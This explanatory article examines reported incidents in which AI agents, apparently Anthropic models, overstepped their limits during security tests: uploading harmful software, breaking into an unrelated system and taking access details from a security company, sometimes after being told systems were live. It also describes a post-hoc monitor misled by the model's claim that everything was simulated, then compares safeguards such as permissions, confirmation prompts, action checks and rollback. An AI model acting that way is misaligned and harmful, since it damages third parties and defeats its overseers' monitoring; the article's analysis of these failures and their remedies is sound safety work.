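Dismissal does not fully explain the incident, however. Anthropic replayed it from just before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model still went ahead in about 45 percent of replays, much as before. A low α would fit this behaviour, but so would placing little value on harm to strangers or not weighing outcomes at all. A blunt statement that the system was live stopped the upload, although in 22 percent of replays the model then searched for a simulated place to put the software.

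Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included the company. In replays, it acted against the company about 69 percent of the time. A notice prohibiting access reduced that to about 23 percent, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

In the other two cases, the agent lacked a safe option, so no decision rule could have selected one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up on a task that had become impossible, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down, then broke into an unrelated system. When Anthropic replayed that run with an approved way to end the task without penalty, the model always gave up within four turns of losing its target.

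These reports can't show what an agent with another decision rule would have done. They contain no payoffs, and nothing in them suggests that the agents used a formal rule. Anthropic's replays varied the evidence, the instructions and the options, but not the rule, and they could not fully reproduce the original conditions. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning in July that the incidents were isolated and not a controlled comparison. The reports are better evidence that a rule needs a complete list of states and a safe option to work.

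### What developers use instead of a weight

Neither Anthropic's assessment nor the accounts of Replit's new safeguards in Fortune and IT Brew mention a published parameter like the Hurwicz weight, but two companies are too few to show that no developer has one. The safeguards these sources describe change the decision table rather than the decision rule.

| Safeguard | How it works | Effect on the table |
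|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Software denies the agent access to, say, a live database | Removes an option |
| Confirmation prompt | A person must approve the action first | Makes asking compulsory |
| Action check | A separate program reviews each proposed action | Removes options case by case |
| Rollback | The system keeps earlier versions of the data | Raises the worst payoff |

Confirmation prompts are the simplest safeguard. A consultant told IT Brew about adding an "are you sure?" step to an agent that might book meetings with the wrong people. Prompts work well for occasional decisions, but a person who sees hundreds of them may stop reading them.

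Anthropic's coding agent has an automatic check that blocks dangerous actions and turns to the user after three blocks in a row. The check was not running during the security tests, but Anthropic later applied it to the records and found that it would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, and only 7 percent of the internal model's.

In the most serious case, a separate monitor that reviews records after the event flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor flagged about 50 percent when Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from it. The claim that everything was simulated had misled the monitor as well.

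Rollback makes some otherwise irreversible actions reversible. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, returning to a checkpoint restores the user's files, the development database and the agent's memory, but never changes the live database. Users can separately return the live database to an earlier point, though Replit keeps only seven days of history on its Core plan. A risk specialist at the consultancy PwC advises leaving critical changes to ordinary scripts, which can also save an "undo file" describing the original state.

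In the original server table, a backup that is certain to work removes the column in which the agent destroys the only copy. This makes the agent much more willing to delete the folder, as the strict plausibility cut-off did earlier, but here the files are actually protected until the backup expires. If the backup keeps seven days of history, an owner who first notices on the eighth day that the files are gone can't recover them.

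*Agentic AI needs an undo button*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, argues that a company should give agents only as much autonomy as its ability to recover from mistakes allows. This is a sensible rule inside a company's own systems, but an executive at Rubrik, which sells rollback software, warned in IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside the company's control are harder to undo. In the Mythos 5 case, the repository removed the harmful software within an hour, but by then the model had obtained the access details it used to enter the security company's database.
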